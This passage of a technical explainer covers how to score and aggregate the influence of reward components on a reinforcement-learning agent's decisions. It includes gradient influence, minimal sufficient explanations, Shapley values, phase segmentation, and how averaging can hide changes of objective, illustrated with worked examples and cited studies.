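Here argmax_a is the action with the highest value, and Q_{¬c} is the weighted sum of all component values except c. The removal test for the delivery vehicle applies the same idea to a short list of actions. For such lists, they suggest comparing action probabilities instead of measuring a distance.

Searching for the best continuous action takes a lot of computation, and small errors in the values can move the answer a long way. Their final version avoids the search by taking a small uphill step of size λ from the policy's action ā, once with the full Q-function and once without component c. The influence is the distance between the two results:

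I_c(s) = λ‖∇_a Q(s,ā) − ∇_a Q_{¬c}(s,ā)‖

The gradient ∇_a measures how steeply the value rises as each part of the action changes. Fractional influence is I_c divided by the sum of all the components' influences, so the scores add up to 1.

This formula simplifies. The full gradient is Σ_k w_k∇_aQ_k, where w_k is the weight of component k in the reward, and the second gradient is the same sum without c. Subtracting leaves a single term:

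I_c(s) = λ|w_c| ‖∇_a Q_c(s,ā)‖

In the gradient version, a component's influence is the steepness of its own weighted value at the chosen action and doesn't depend on the other components. MacGlashan and colleagues illustrate influence with a drawing of three components, and explain that one scores low because another outweighs it. That explanation fits the version that uses the best actions. In the gradient version, a component scores low only if its own value is nearly flat around the chosen action, however strongly the others oppose it.

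The simplification has an odd consequence for well-trained agents. At the best action, if it is not at a limit such as full throttle, the total gradient is zero, because otherwise a small change would improve it. If only two components have a nonzero gradient there, then

w_1∇_aQ_1 = −w_2∇_aQ_2

The two gradients are equally long, and each component has a fractional influence of exactly one half.

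For example, an agent might choose a throttle a between 0 and 1. Its progress value, −9(a − 1)², is highest at full throttle, and its safety value, −a², is highest at zero. Their sum is highest at 0.9.

| | Preferred throttle | Slope at 0.9 | Fractional influence | Change in throttle if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 1 | +1.8 | 50% | 0.9 |
| Safety | 0 | −1.8 | 50% | 0.1 |

The progress reward largely determines the throttle, and removing it would stop the vehicle. The version of the score that uses the best actions gives progress nine times the influence of safety, while the gradient version scores the two equally.

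With more than two active components, the scores can differ, but none can exceed one half at such an optimum. Each gradient must cancel the sum of the others, so its length cannot exceed the sum of their lengths.

A steady split near 50:50 in a plot of fractional influence is therefore no evidence that the agent gives two objectives equal importance. A share well above one half, as for the dominant component in the walking robot's influence trace, needs a specific explanation. The action may be at a limit. If progress in the example instead rose by 4 points per unit of throttle, the agent would choose full throttle, where the slopes are +4 and −2 and progress has a two-thirds share. The policy may also have settled on an action other than the best one for its Q-function, or the plot may leave out a component such as SAC's entropy bonus. SAC also optimises a distribution of actions, so the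 gradients need not cancel exactly at the average one.

Gradient influence is more informative when the policy is still far from its best action. On the obstacle course for two-legged robots, MacGlashan and colleagues found that the falling penalty had more influence than the forward reward early in training, when the agent often stood still. They then raised the penalty's weight gradually from 0.01 to 1 instead of keeping it at 1 throughout, and forward progress over the first 200,000 training updates improved significantly across ten runs. The penalty had been holding the agent back, as its high influence suggested, although near-zero predictions for the forward reward were also a sign of the problem.

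For a trained agent with only one or two continuous controls, it is often practical to evaluate a grid of actions and use the version of the score that uses the best actions. A plot that uses gradients instead should also show their unscaled size, because two opposing slopes of 180 and two of 0.018 both appear as 50:50, but only the first pair represents a serious conflict.

### Which alternative action to compare with

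Suppose the delivery vehicle can also stop, with values of 10 for progress, 8 for safety and 0 for fuel. Stopping totals 18, the lowest of the three actions. The chosen action scores 40 more than stopping on progress, 3 less on safety and 2 less on fuel, so progress alone forms the MSX. Progress therefore explains why the vehicle moved instead of stopping, while safety explains why it did not take the faster route.

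The extra action also changes the result of the removal test. Without safety, the vehicle takes the faster route, as before. Without progress, the totals become 3, −4 and 8, so it stops. Removing either component now changes the choice, although with all components included, the chosen action and its closest competitor are the same as before.

Answering the question "why p rather than q?" requires choosing q, the action to compare against. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) make this choice for a simulated car with five actions. They use the agent's second-best action by default because it is the most likely alternative and often the most informative one for non-experts. Their method also allows the worst action or one that the user picks.

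The second-best action is a sensible default alternative for scoring one decision, but over a whole phase it can change from step to step. If stopping became slightly more valuable than the faster route, the governing component would change from safety to progress even though the chosen action's values had barely moved. An engineer should record the alternative alongside every score and check whether an apparent switch in the governing component coincides with a change of alternative.

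The other problem arises when an agent has many similar actions. If the second-best action is to steer half a degree further left, every difference in component value is tiny and may be mostly estimation error. A fixed alternative, such as doing nothing, avoids both problems, but sometimes no reasonable agent would consider it. Scoring each decision against both the second-best action and the fixed alternative takes little computation, since the component values for all actions are already available.

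### Weights

Many reward functions multiply each component by a weight before adding them up. The scores have to use the weighted values, because those determine the choice. Suppose the reward function multiplies safety by 4, but the engineer recorded the unweighted values, 1.25 for the chosen action and −0.75 for the alternative. The differences would then be −2, +2 and −1, which add up to −1, as if the vehicle had taken the worse action. A negative total is a sign that either the weights are missing or the component values do not describe the policy that made the choice.

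Reducing a component's weight also gives a finer test than removing the component. In the original example, multiplying the safety component by a factor w changes the chosen action's lead to 8w − 3. The choice reverses when w falls below 0.375, so halving the safety weight would not change it. A second decision that reversed at 0.95 would be much more sensitive to the safety weight, even though removing safety reverses both. The test applies only to the next action, since a retrained agent would also behave differently afterwards.

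How the reward is divided into components matters as much as their weights. In *TalkToAgent* (2025), a language model reads the reward function's code, identifies meaningful components and rewrites the function to return each one separately. This saves work, but it means the model's output determines, for example, whether speed and tilt count as one component or two. Since MSX counts components, splitting one large advantage into several small ones can change which component comes first.

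### When either component would be enough

Removing one component at a time can miss components that jointly decided the action. If the differences are +6 for progress, +6 for safety and −3 for fuel, the chosen action leads by 9. Removing either progress or safety still leaves a lead of 3, so both components score zero, even though removing both would change the choice.

MSX has the opposite problem. Either advantage is sufficient on its own, so the set contains only one of them. Juozapaitis and colleagues break ties first by the larger sum and then by alphabetical order, so progress gets the credit here only because it comes before safety in the alphabet. With learned values, the two advantages might be 6.1 and 5.9 on one step and 5.9 and 6.1 on the next. The MSX would then alternate between progress and safety while the agent's reasons stayed the same, and a phase summary could wrongly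 report a series of switches.

A related ambiguity arises when the chosen action is better on every reward component. Juozapaitis and colleagues state that the MSX is then empty. However, their formula requires a sum strictly greater than zero, so a program that follows it literally returns the largest advantage instead of an empty set. The two readings can produce quite different counts in a phase with many such decisions.

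Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it, are an obvious candidate for dividing credit among reward components. The method adds the players in every possible order, records how much the result changes when each player joins, and averages each player's changes over all the orders. The shares add up to the total change, as *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) sets out. That paper divides credit among the features of a state, such as position or speed, rather than among reward components. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also divides credit among features, using the change in an action's probability from when none of the features are known to when all of them are.

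*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) distinguishes explaining an agent's behaviour from predicting its return. In its example, an agent follows the directions on signs but ignores the distances. The distances help an observer predict the agent's return but explain nothing about its behaviour. Similarly, a reward component that makes up a large share of the value but doesn't differ between actions helps predict the return without explaining the agent's choice.

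Whether Shapley values are useful for reward components depends on which result they divide among the components. If it is the chosen action's lead in points, they add nothing. The lead is the sum of the components' action differences, so each component contributes the same amount whatever order the components are added in, and its Shapley value equals its action difference.

The method does help if the result is instead the choice itself, counted as 1 when the components added so far favour the chosen action and 0 otherwise. In the example with +6, +6 and −3, the result becomes 1 as soon as either progress or safety is added, so those two each receive half the credit and fuel receives none. In the original state, safety receives all the credit. The calculation also takes little compute, because eight components have only 256 combinations and each requires only adding stored values.

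But the shares do not show whether the agent needed both progress and safety or only one of them. With differences of +6, +6 and −8, the agent needs both, and progress and safety receive two thirds each while fuel receives minus one third. The two also tie when the fuel difference is −3, although either one is then sufficient. Removing pairs of components as well as single ones distinguishes the two cases. With −3, the choice reverses only when both progress and safety are removed, whereas with −8, removing either one reverses it.

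## Dividing the task into phases and combining the scores

A flight of 300 steps produces 300 sets of scores. To summarise them by phase, an engineer has to choose which steps to group together and how to combine their scores. Either choice can change which component appears to govern a phase, even when every score is correct.

### Fixing the phases in advance

The simplest phases are fixed ranges of time steps, such as steps 1 to 100 and 101 to 200. Defining them requires no knowledge of the task, and they suit tasks that run to a fixed schedule. They work poorly for the lander because at step 150 one craft may be hovering while another is already on the ground. Dividing each episode into equal fractions lines up the starts and ends, but if a craft rests on the pad for as long as it flew, its whole flight falls in the first half.

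The engineer can use events such as the first leg contact to align flights of different lengths. This requires a rule for flights in which the legs touch down twice because the craft bounced, and for flights in which they never touch down. Leaving out flights without a leg contact would remove some of the crashes, which are the flights a safety engineer most needs to see.

An expert can also draw borders in the space of states, for example at one craft-length above the pad. Each state then belongs to a phase regardless of what came before or after, so the same phases work for different agents and for states that no agent has visited. But an agent can be in the same region for different reasons. A lander just above the pad may be coming down or climbing away from a bad approach, and the definition has to include the direction of travel to separate the two. A craft that hovers at the border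 may also cross it many times, which creates a string of one-step phases. Setting a lower border for entering the phase near the pad than for leaving it prevents this.

If no expert is available, a clustering algorithm can group similar states. *xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) does this for simulated agents that have to reach a goal without collisions. It draws a graph in which each node is a cluster of states and each arrow is an action, with the probability of moving to the next cluster. It also trains one Q-function for the task reward and another for the risk of breaking a safety constraint, and shows the average value of both for each cluster. Some agents have a separate safety policy that takes over when the risk is too high. For these agents, *xSRL* labels an action "task" or "safety" according to which policy made most of the decisions in the cluster.

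The cluster averages only roughly approximated the values of individual states. Over about 2,000 simulated steps, the normalised error was 33% to 63% for risk and 26% to 39% for the task value, depending on the agent. The paper's introduction reports a risk error below 33.5%, which fits only one of the five agents. The task and safety labels were right for 59% of decisions with one agent and 95% with another. The task policy made most of the decisions for the agent with 95% accuracy, so labelling every decision "task" would also have scored well.

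An agent can act for different reasons in similar states, so clustering the states can group steps taken for different reasons into one phase. An algorithm can instead divide the task where the scores change, but the phases then depend on which score is used.

### Grouping decisions, not payments

A reward can govern a choice long before the agent receives it. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, for example, a simulated taxi earns 10 points for picking up its passenger and 20 for the drop-off, loses 1 point per move, and loses 100 if it runs out of fuel. Each attempted move uses one unit of fuel and has a 10% chance of failing because of traffic.

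With 10 units of fuel, the taxi usually drives straight to the passenger and completes the drop-off around step 9 or 10. With 9 units, it usually refuels first, picks up the passenger from about step 18 and completes the drop-off between steps 23 and 29.

A rough calculation suggests why. The direct trip takes eight moves, so the taxi can complete it despite two traffic delays with 10 units of fuel, but only one with 9. The chance of more delays than that is about 7% with 10 units and 23% with 9, so the expected penalty is about 7 or 23 points, ignoring discounting and the option of turning back. The detour adds at least 14 steps and loses about a point on each, so it is worthwhile with 9 units of fuel but not with 10.

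The fuel penalty thus appears to determine the taxi's first move, several steps before the fuel could run out, even though the taxi never incurs the penalty on most trips. A log of the detour would contain only the small negative rewards for driving, so labelling the phase from that log would credit the wrong component.

The method recovers this timing by splitting each component value by future step:

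Q_c(s,a) = Σ_h γʰ R_{h,c}(s,a)

Here R_{h,c}(s,a) is the expected reward from component c exactly h steps after action a. Subtracting the same sum for an alternative action b, and stopping after H steps, gives the action difference up to a chosen horizon:

Δ_{c,H}(s,a,b) = Σ_{h=0}^{H−1} γʰ [R_{h,c}(s,a) − R_{h,c}(s,b)]

The explanation can depend on the horizon. In another state, the researchers compared driving south, the best action, with driving east. At step 5 the fuel penalty favoured south, but at step 6 that advantage had gone because the two routes carried similar risks. By step 29, smaller penalties for driving and refuelling strongly favoured south. A summary that looked only five steps ahead would attribute the choice to a fuel-penalty advantage that disappears at the next step.

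Cutting off the sum can also discard most of the value. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the missing part can reach γᴴ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and a horizon of 30 steps, that is 74 out of a possible 100. Towers and colleagues avoid this loss by having the network predict each of the next N rewards separately, with one more output for everything after them, so the outputs still add up to the Q-value.

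They illustrate the idea with a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With γ = 0.95, the chest has a discounted value of 3.26 points and the coins 3.52, because the drone reaches most of the coins sooner, so it flies down. If the chest held 5 points, its discounted value would be 4.07 and the drone would fly up, so the treasure would govern a decision several steps before the drone reached it.

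A reward soon after a decision can be equally misleading. In the video game Seaquest, Towers and colleagues compared firing immediately with doing nothing. The agent expected the reward either way, only slightly later if it did nothing, and after that the predictions converged. The choice therefore affected only the delay. With γ = 0.99, a five-step delay reduces a reward's discounted value by about 5%.

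An engineer should therefore assign each score to the step at which the agent chose its action, and can separately record the delay until the reward arrives. Predictions of this delay are less precise for distant rewards. In Space Invaders, the agent confidently predicted rewards 6 and 15 steps ahead, but its prediction for the fourth reward was spread over steps 30 to 40.

### Rules for combining the scores

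Suppose a phase contains ten decisions. In nine of them, the chosen action is better than the alternative by 3 points on progress and 1 point on safety. In the tenth, it is 5 points worse on progress and 40 points better on safety. Let Δ_{c,t} be the action difference for component c at decision t, and m_{c,t} its absolute value. Let win_{c,t} be 1 if component c has the largest advantage at decision t, and 0 otherwise. The weight w_t is the chosen action's total lead, which is 4 points in each of the first nine decisions and 35 in the tenth.

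| Rule | Formula for component c | Progress | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean share | (1/n) Σ_t (m_{c,t} / Σ_k m_{k,t}) | 69% | 31% |
| Mean absolute difference | (1/n) Σ_t m_{c,t} | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| Median absolute difference | median of m_{c,t} over t | 3 | 1 |
| Decisions won | (1/n) Σ_t win_{c,t} | 90% | 10% |
| Decisions won, weighted by lead | Σ_t w_t win_{c,t} / Σ_t w_t | 51% | 49% |

Progress governs the phase under four of these rules and safety governs it under the other, although all five use the same scores. Counting decisions shows how often each component prevails, so it supports statements such as "progress governs 90% of decisions", but it gives a narrow win the same weight as a 40-point one. The median describes a typical decision and is insensitive to extreme values, so replacing the 40 with 4,000 would not change the result.

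The mean absolute difference is the rule most familiar from other fields. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2022) observe in *Summarize with Caution* that many common tools describe a whole model by averaging the absolute values of local scores. They call the results "makeshift" because the local methods were not designed for describing whole models. Removing the signs mixes components that support the agent's choices with components that oppose them, so a penalty that counts against every chosen action can rank first.

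Taking absolute values also prevents errors from cancelling. If a component has no real effect on the choice but each of its learned differences is wrong by 5 points in either direction, the mean absolute difference is 5 however many decisions are averaged. The mean of the signed differences falls towards zero if the errors cancel, but they may not cancel completely, because an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate tends to pick actions whose values it overestimates.

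Weighting by the lead gives more importance to decisions where a different action would have lowered the expected return more. Another possible weight is the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values in a state. HIGHLIGHTS, which Septon and colleagues used to select states to show people, ranks states by this gap. The gap can be large because one action is very bad, even when several others are equally good. The lead over the second-best action avoids this problem, but it gives almost no weight to a state where two actions avoid a disaster about equally well.

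The result also depends on whether one calculates the shares before or after averaging. Suppose two components have values of 100 and 10 at one decision, and 1 and 9 at another. The first component's share is 91% at the first decision and 10% at the second, so its mean share is about 50%. If one averages the values first, they become 50.5 and 9.5, and the first component's share is 84%.

The second calculation is a weighted version of the first:

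share of means = Σ_t T_t share_{c,t} / Σ_t T_t

where T_t is the total size of the component values at decision t. The totals are 110 and 10, so the first decision counts eleven times as much as the second. For component values, this weighting is hard to justify. A bonus that the agent collects on every step has a large value early in an episode and a small one near the end, simply because fewer steps remain, so early decisions would dominate a phase. For action differences, the same weighting emphasises decisions with larger differences between the actions, which may be what the engineer wants.

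Pooling flights raises a similar problem. If nine landers each spend 100 steps near the pad and a tenth hovers there for 1,100 steps, the tenth lander accounts for 55% of the decisions. Averaging within each flight first, and then across flights, reduces its weight to 10%. The result then describes a randomly chosen flight, rather than a randomly chosen decision as the pooled figure does.

### Visited states or an even grid

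An engineer who defines phases as regions of states can score either the states the agent visits or an even grid of states covering the region. Both methods take a weighted average, Σ_s d(s)x_c(s), where x_c(s) is component c's score in state s. The weight d(s) is the fraction of visits that are to s in the first method, and is the same for every grid state in the second.

Counting the agent's decisions and counting grid points can give opposite results. In a region with 100 grid points, progress might govern at ten and safety at the other 90. If the agent spends 95% of its time at those ten points, progress governs 95% of its decisions but only 10% of the grid.

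Weighting states by how often the agent visits them describes how it behaves in use, so this is the natural choice for a phase summary. However, the resulting scores depend on how the episodes start and give little weight to emergencies that are rare in the recordings. A grid of states covers those emergencies and makes it easy to compare mirror-image situations without running the simulator, but it also includes states the agent hardly ever reaches, where its learned values are least reliable.

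The average over an even grid also depends on the scale used, so equal steps in distance give a different average from equal steps in the logarithm of distance. A grid is impractical for large state spaces. Ten values for each of the lander's six continuous measurements, combined with the four possible leg contacts, give four million states, some of them impossible, such as a leg touching the ground while the lander is high above the pad.

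### Reward regions in air combat

The method of averaging component values over expert-drawn regions comes from Saldiran, Hasanzade and colleagues (2024), in *Towards global explainability of artificial intelligence agent tactics in close air combat*. An earlier agent of theirs had flown against a copy of itself from symmetrical starting positions, and its advantage had varied inconsistently between regions. To find out why, they moved to a simpler two-dimensional simulation in which the agent can change speed, turn, do both or do nothing, nine actions in all. They trained a separate Q-network for each of three reward components:

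| Component | What it rewards | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Aiming (antenna train angle, ATA) | Pointing at the target | 0.4 |
| Tail position (aspect angle, AA) | Being behind the target | 0.4 |
| Distance (line of sight, LOS) | Being within a suitable firing range | 0.2 |

The first two angles also define the regions. An antenna train angle of 0° means the agent points straight at the target, and an aspect angle of 180° means the target points straight at the agent. The researchers took four regions from the air-combat literature and divided each into four quadrants by which side each angle lies on. This produced 16 phases, some of which are mirror images of one another.

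In each region, they calculated every component's share of the total value expected from the chosen action. The component with the largest average contribution, regardless of sign, was the dominant one. With the aircraft 2,000 metres apart, the first quadrant gave these results:

| Region | Antenna train angle | Aspect angle | Governing component by value share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on | Up to 45° | At least 135° | Aiming |
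| Offensive | Up to 90°, excluding head-on | Any | Aiming |
| Defensive | Over 90° | Over 90° | Aiming |
| Neutral | Over 90° | Below 90° | Tail position |

Aiming led only slightly in the head-on region, where all three components had similar values, and by more in the defensive region. Saldiran and colleagues suggest that a human operator might expect the opposite priority there, with the agent trying to get behind the target before turning to face it. They also note that the agent's expectations did not fully reflect the training weights. A component's value depends on how much reward the agent can collect as well as on its weight, so this mismatch alone is not a fault.

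Mirror-image regions gave different results, although they should have given equal ones. Tail position governed the neutral region in the first and third quadrants, but the shares of all three components differed between the two. A summary that named only the governing component would not have shown this difference. The researchers suspected unbalanced training, possibly caused by the random starting positions.

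They also drew colour maps, which show individual states instead of regional averages. Red stands for aiming, green for tail position and blue for distance. The brightness of each colour is

|Q_c(s,a)| / max_k |Q_k(s,a)|

so the largest component always has full brightness, and white means that all three are equal. The method cannot show more than three components. Maps for distances of 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 metres showed that the differences between mirror-image states shrank as the aircraft came closer together. Training flights began with relative distances of up to 1,000 metres, so the agent may simply have had less experience at 2,000 metres, the distance behind the regional table. Weighting the states by visits would help show how much the asymmetry matters in practice.

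Two simulated flights suggest it does matter. Both began 1,000 metres from a target that flew in a straight line, from mirror-image positions in the neutral region. In the first, the agent turned sharply left, and aiming was the largest component during the turn. As the agent then closed in, the distance component's share gradually rose. In the second, the agent turned sharply right, and its expected rewards were similar to those in the first flight for ten seconds, but the distance component's value then fell and the agent failed to approach.

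A snapshot at 20 seconds showed why. Slowing down had the highest total value, mainly because of tail position, while the distance component alone favoured speeding up and turning left. The researchers found this conflict by comparing actions at one moment, a comparison their regional shares do not include.

In a third flight, the agent fought a copy of itself from equally offensive positions. The tail-position component rose first, and the aiming component followed as the agent turned towards its opponent. An advantage of plots along a trajectory is that they keep events in order. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) likewise combines trajectories with the sources of reward and saliency maps.

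The main weakness of the regional results is that they use value share. In one example state, Saldiran and colleagues found that each component had almost the same value for the rejected actions as for the chosen one. They had expected speeding up and turning right to score lower, because that would put the agent in front of its enemy. When values are so similar, a component's large share does very little to explain why the agent chose its action.

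The regional table is therefore best read as showing what the agent expects to receive. It can still reveal asymmetries, but identifying which component governs the agent's choices would require the differences between actions, which the researchers could calculate from the trained networks.

The researchers moved from single states to regions partly because the component values changed suddenly between neighbouring states and were hard to follow. Averaging over a region removes these jumps, whether they come from estimation errors or real changes in what the agent is pursuing.

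### Linking features to rewards

In *BEERL* (Both Ends Explanations for Reinforcement Learning), Terra, Inam and Fersman (2022) measure how much each input feature, such as height or speed, contributes to each component value. They pool these contributions over many states to explain the whole agent, once with the reward weights and once without them.

Weighting the reward components can reverse their ranking. In a task where a cart has to balance a pole, most features contributed more to the value of the component for the cart's position than to that of the component for the pole's angle. After the researchers applied weights of 0.2 for position and 0.8 for angle, the angle component dominated.

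The averages for their lander also show that the component with the largest value may not be the strongest reason for choosing an action. The lander's reward has seven components and no separate crash or landing term. When the lander does nothing, the position component accounts for about 75% of the average weighted value. Firing the main engine instead adds 21 points for velocity and 8 for angle but loses 10 for position. Velocity is therefore the strongest reason to fire, although its average value is only a quarter of position's.

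Even these differences between averages can mislead. In the cart task, the weighted averages for pushing left and pushing right differ by only 0.04 points for position and 0.02 for angle. Presumably each push is better in about half the states, so the differences cancel out. A phase summary should subtract the values within each state before averaging.

Terra and colleagues also compare the contributions with a table in which an engineer states how relevant each feature should be to each component. This comparison gave a "focus value" of 0.91 for the cart and 0.75 for the lander after weighting. The lander scored lower partly because its angle component depended more on features other than the speed of rotation. A low score can mean that the agent has a problem or that the engineer's expectations were wrong. The published summaries cover the whole task, but one could calculate the same contributions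 separately for descent, approach and touchdown to see which features drive each component in each phase.

### Borrowing from supervised learning

Researchers who explain classifiers face a similar problem when they combine thousands of local explanations. *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models* (van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas, 2019) proposes several rules for combining them, under the name GALE. *Topological Representations of Local Explanations* (2022) uses the same name for an unrelated method that compares the overall shapes of sets of explanations.

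Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, set out GALE's rules for classifiers that read text. If a word matters to a classification A⁺ times and does not matter A⁻ times, its average importance is

A⁺ / (A⁺ + A⁻)

A word that occurs only once and matters that time gets the highest possible score. An earlier rule, the square root of A⁺, has the opposite weakness. It favours words such as "the", which occur so often that even occasional errors in the local explanations add up.

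The same problem arises when some reward components matter only in special circumstances. Suppose a collision penalty differs noticeably between actions in 4 of 1,000 decisions and governs all 4, while fuel differs noticeably in all 1,000 and governs 300. By the average rule, the collision penalty scores 100% and fuel 30%, but by the total count, fuel scores 300 and the penalty 4. A phase summary should report both that the penalty governs 0.4% of all decisions and that it governs every decision in which it differs noticeably between actions.

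Another GALE rule lowers the score of a word that matters equally to every class. Applied to phases, it would lower the score of a component that governs throughout the task. This would help show what distinguishes the phases, but would hide that the component governs all of them. Li, Cummings and Mintz (2020), in *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction*, report that van der Linden and colleagues found different rules worked best for tasks with two classes and tasks with more. A single rule is therefore unlikely to suit every agent.

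A different approach is to keep a few representative explanations instead of averaging them. Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *EXPLAINREDUCE*, start with hundreds of simple models, each of which imitates a complex model near one data point. They then look for a small set S that covers as many points as possible:

C(S,ε) = (number of points for which some model in S has an error of at most ε) / n

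A greedy search adds the model that covers the most new points, and always reaches at least 63% of the best possible coverage for that number of models. Another version minimises the average error, and a third balances coverage and error. In tests on selected datasets, five models imitated the complex model about as well as the full set of 500, and sometimes better.

For a phase summary, the engineer could select a few real decisions whose action differences closely match those of many others. One might represent "progress outweighs fuel" and another "safety outweighs progress". These examples would preserve combinations that averages don't show. But ExplainReduce needs local models that can make predictions for other points, whereas a list of action differences describes only one decision. Matching the lists directly would be simpler, but the published accuracy results would not apply.

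Li and colleagues also select local explanations, but they require each one to meet a minimum accuracy, because a good average can include poor explanations. For tasks with several classes, their method reached 90% accuracy while covering 40% to 50% of cases, compared with 70% accuracy for methods that had to explain every case. A phase summary could likewise mark some decisions as unclear instead of assigning all of them to a component.

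Representative decisions can still miss brief events. In a flight of 300 steps, six steps of correcting a dangerous tilt add only 2 percentage points of coverage, so a greedy search may never select them. Seppäläinen and colleagues say their main limitation is that the selection ignores how the points assigned to each model are distributed. For an agent, that distribution includes the order of the points in time. The same two representative decisions could describe an agent that prioritises progress for a long stretch and then safety for another, or one that switches between the two on every step.

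## How averaging hides a change of objective

Averages also discard the order of an agent's decisions, so an agent that weighs progress against safety at every step can have the same average scores as one that switches from progress to safety partway through. Averaging can hide such a switch in several ways, often at once. The examples below are invented, and the agent in them has two reward components, progress and safety. Unless stated otherwise, each component has a score between 0 and 1 at every decision, such as its share of the absolute action differences, and the two scores add up to 1.

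### Switches at different times

Suppose that in every 100-step episode, safety governs the agent at first and progress governs it later. The switch is equally likely to come at any step from 30 to 70. The progress score is 0.1 before the switch and 0.9 after it.

An engineer who averages the scores at each time step gets a smooth ramp. The mean progress score stays at 0.1 until step 30, climbs in a straight line, and levels off at 0.9 at step 70. At step 50 it is 0.5, a score that no episode ever has. If T is the step at which an episode switches, then

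mean score at step t = 0.1 + 0.8 × P(T ≤ t)

The ramp's slope depends on how much the switch times vary between episodes, not on how fast the agent switches. The ramp rises by 0.02 per step, while every episode jumps by 0.8 at once. If all the switches came between steps 45 and 55, the ramp would be four times as steep, but the agent would switch no faster.

Psychologists met this problem when they averaged learning curves across people or animals. *Slow or sudden*, a review of learning research, traces the objection to Krechevsky, who argued in the 1930s that one has to study each animal individually. In the 1950s, Estes warned that infinitely many sets of individual curves can produce the same mean curve.

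Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, demonstrated the effect with 50 simulated learners. Each guessed at first, getting about half the answers right, and then jumped to near-perfect accuracy in a single block of six trials. The jump came around block 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 32 blocks. The mean curve rose gradually over the 100 blocks and matched none of the learners.

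Real people often learn in jumps too. The Psychonomic Society's *Power Steps to Perfection* describes four tasks in which the group's learning curve was smooth, but a smooth curve best described only 14% to 22% of the participants. The rest improved in steps. One person's curve can also be an average of jumps. Jensen (1963) plotted single items from a memorised list, separately for each person, and found that accuracy jumped from guessing to nearly 100% on one trial. A score for the whole list would rise gradually because the jumps happen on different trials. In the same way, a shaping reward that combines position, speed and tilt can seem to lose influence gradually when its parts drop out one by one.

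Hayes's remedy, the backward learning curve, aligns learners at the point where each reaches a set standard and then averages their results. Smith and Ell used a standard of 83% correct, sustained over many blocks. In two experiments with people, accuracy jumped from 56% to 97% in one and from 55% to 96% in the other.

Lining up the data in this way can also create a jump where none exists. Suppose progress and safety are equally likely to win each decision. If an engineer lines up the episodes at the first decision that progress wins, progress wins 0% of decisions before that point, 100% at it and 50% afterwards. Requiring a long run of wins weakens this effect but does not remove it. Smith and Ell checked their result by simulating 676 combinations of true accuracy before and after the jump, 10,000 times each. The method barely exaggerated a change as large as the one people showed, because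 someone who is guessing rarely gets 83% right by luck. The risk of exaggeration would be greater for a smaller change that starts closer to that standard.

### Short switches

An average over time can hide a brief change even in a single episode. Suppose safety scores 0.95 for 5 steps of a 400-step episode and 0.05 for the other 395:

(5 × 0.95 + 395 × 0.05) / 400 ≈ 0.06

Without the five steps, the mean would be 0.05. Smoothing a plot of the scores also hides these steps. A moving average over 50 steps never rises above 0.14, so safety never appears to govern. Averaging over many episodes hides them too if they come at a random time in each episode, because the mean curve is then nearly flat at 0.06.

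The median and the 95th percentile are both 0.05 here, so they don't show the switch. The 99th percentile is 0.95, but only because the switch takes up more than 1% of the episode (1.25%). It would not show a three-step switch. The maximum score and the longest run of decisions governed by safety are better for finding such events, although a single wrong estimate can produce a high maximum.

MacGlashan and colleagues' walking robot shows why brief changes in the governing reward component matter. The falling penalty governed the robot's behaviour briefly at the edge of a pit, and again at a later obstacle, where it remained dominant and the robot stood still. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that the robot may need more exploration if that obstacle is passable.

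The penalty does what a designer would want at the pit, but at the obstacle it may be keeping the robot from learning to get across. An average over the whole run doesn't distinguish the two cases. For example, one robot might walk for 600 steps and then stand still for 200 while the falling penalty governs its behaviour. Another might complete the course in 800 steps, with the penalty governing only during 40 near-falls of 5 steps each. The penalty governs 25% of the steps in both runs.

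### Differences that cancel

Signed scores, such as action differences, can cancel when one averages them. Suppose a delivery vehicle takes a risk in half of its decisions and avoids one in the other half, with these differences between the chosen action and the alternative:

| | Progress | Safety | Total lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a risk | +12 | −8 | +4 |
| Avoiding a risk | −4 | +8 | +4 |
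| Mean | +4 | 0 | +4 |

Without safety in the sum, the lead in the second row would be −4, so half of the vehicle's choices would reverse. A reader who saw only the means would conclude that the vehicle pursues progress and that safety has no effect.

Researchers who explain prediction models call this problem aggregation bias. Gkolemis, Dalamagas and colleagues (2023), in *RHALE*, illustrate it with an output that depends on three inputs, each between −1 and 1:

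y = 0.2x₁ − 5x₂ + 10x₂·[x₃ > 0] + noise

The bracket equals 1 when x₃ is positive and 0 otherwise, so each unit increase in x₂ lowers the output by 5 when x₃ is negative and raises it by 5 when x₃ is positive. Accumulated local effects, a standard method, averages these slopes and gives a flat line for x₂. It also gives a flat line for x₃, whose slope is zero almost everywhere because x₃ only switches the direction of x₂'s effect. The two plots look the same, although x₂ strongly affects every prediction.

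RHALE adds the standard deviation of the individual effects, which Gkolemis and colleagues call heterogeneity. It is 5 for x₂ and 0 for x₃. The method also plots the full distribution of effects, which for x₂ has one cluster near −5 and another near +5. The standard deviation alone would not show these clusters, because effects scattered evenly around zero could also have a standard deviation of 5.

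The standard deviation also measures the error from using a single average. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) shows that squared heterogeneity equals the smallest mean squared error that a single average curve can achieve in a region. The vehicle's safety differences have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 8, so even the best single number has a root-mean-square error of 8 points.

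Averaging absolute values prevents the cancellation, but it gives the vehicle's safety component the same score of 8 as a component that favours every chosen action by 8 points. The signed mean and standard deviation together distinguish the two. Safety has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 8, while the other component has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 0.

### Phase borders in the wrong place

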